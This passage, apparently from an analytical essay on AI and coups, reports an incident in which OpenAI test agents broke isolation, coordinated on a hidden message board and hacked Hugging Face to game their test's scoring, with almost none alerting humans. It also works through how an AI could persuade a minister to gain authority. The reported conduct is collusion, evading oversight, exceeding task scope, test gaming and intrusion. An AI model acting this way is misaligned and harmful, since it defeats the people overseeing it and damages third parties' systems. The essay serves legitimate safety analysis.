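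It might not matter to an AI seeking a position that persuasion fades, because a minister would only need to stay persuaded until she signed the order giving it access. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that misaligned AI systems could sway the people who audit them. But the stakes in the experiments were low, and participants had agreed to a long conversation with a stranger. A minister might never read an AI's message, and an experienced official may be harder to persuade than a survey participant.

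Persuading individuals is also a different task from making a coup's victory look certain. In the earlier worked example, a commander outside the plot gave the coup a 0.3 chance of success and would join only if that chance were above 0.5. If he values siding with the plotters at *L*, the chance he needs falls to 0.5 − *L*/10. An AI trying to win him over to the cause would therefore have to raise *L* above 2, which is half of the 4 he would lose by backing the losing side. An officer with his career and life at stake loses a great deal by guessing wrong, so a shift of a few points on an opinion scale is unlikely to be enough.

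An AI could try to change what each commander expects the others to do by privately telling each of twenty commanders that the other nineteen have joined. Even if they all believed it, private messages would not make it common knowledge, and any of them could phone a colleague to check. Any of them could also report the approach. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that none of the twenty does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

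Persuading one person who already has authority is far safer for the plotter. On the same assumption, a single approach goes unreported 90% of the time, and a minister who agrees can then give orders that the commanders expect one another to obey. Persuasion is therefore most dangerous when it lets the plotter use someone else's position. If a capable AI would proceed this way, position still decides the outcome, but keeping the AI out of important posts protects less than it seems to.

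The other way to acquire a position through skill is to break into an institution's systems. In July 2026, AI agents gained deep access to the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### How AI agents join one another

The attack on Hugging Face is also the best evidence of how AI agents behave when others ask them to join something improper. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, but many found a way to leave one another messages. About 1,200 used the resulting message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the board and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both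 AI safety organisations.

ExploitGym requires an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw, and its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to complete that way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and many thought Hugging Face might hold information about how the test was scored.

The 58% share (700 of 1,200) understates how readily the agents joined, because it includes agents that were not active on the board when the attack began to spread. More than 90% of the 533 agents active at that point joined, most of them soon after one agent had found a way in and another had reproduced it.

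The agent that made this discovery had no rank, but the others could test its claim themselves. An undecided colonel can't do that when a stranger announces on the radio that distant garrisons have joined a coup. Agents that can check one another's results may therefore not need a high-ranking leader to tell them which side is winning.

Some agents nevertheless acquired something like a position. One had an unusually large budget of computing time and had inherited the notes of the agent that founded the board. Although nobody had appointed it, it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Once the attack was under way, different agents took over much of the coordination, including one that had made a later breakthrough. Authority in an army rarely moves so quickly to whoever has just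 been useful.

Agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing the test, so that others could learn from the results. Officers, by contrast, told Singh that they would not sacrifice their men to a lost cause. But some of these agents thought they had little left to lose because they believed they had already failed.

That belief also means the high rate of joining may reflect low stakes more than any special talent for acting together. Under the launch rule, someone with almost nothing to lose will act on even a tiny chance of success. A captain who joins a failed coup may face a firing squad, but an agent with an impossible task could expect to fail the test whatever it did, so it had little to lose by joining.

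Wijk and colleagues also looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scoring system, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have more than one reason, and an AI system classified the reasons without a careful human check. On these figures, most agents joined because they hoped to find something useful to their own aims or the group's, and only a minority joined because another agent had told them to. Some treated the others' participation as a reason to join. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

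Although the attack involved 700 agents, it is closer to one or two observations than to hundreds. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies given similar tasks and messages will tend to reason alike. This could help a plotter, because an agent can predict what its copies will do far better than a colonel can predict what his colleagues will do. According to one researcher, OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain why they accepted assignments so readily, but the investigation did not examine this possibility.

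The most worrying difference from a human plot is that no agent informed on the others. The investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a human. Human plotters fear informers, and governments reward officers who report a conspiracy. Some agents saw no easy way to report what was happening, so developers could learn a lot by providing one and seeing whether agents used it.

A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had asked for its consent complied. The agents could therefore recognise limits, but doing so rarely stopped them.

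The agents also based their plans on a false belief. Within hours they had worked out the answers the test required, but they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so they could have gotten perfect scores by submitting those answers. Instead, hundreds of agents worked for days to get around it. Having more agents and computing time did not correct the belief they all shared, which is some reason to doubt that a very capable planner would avoid every serious error.

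One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get. A reader suggested a simpler interpretation: the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication and concealment useful for that. The transcripts support the reader's view of the motive, since the agents were mostly trying to beat a test, not to gain power over people. That is only partly reassuring, because an agent with some other goal might find the same kind of cooperation useful. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

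The attack faded after many of the agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. The agents' organisation gave them no control over the people who ran the machines.
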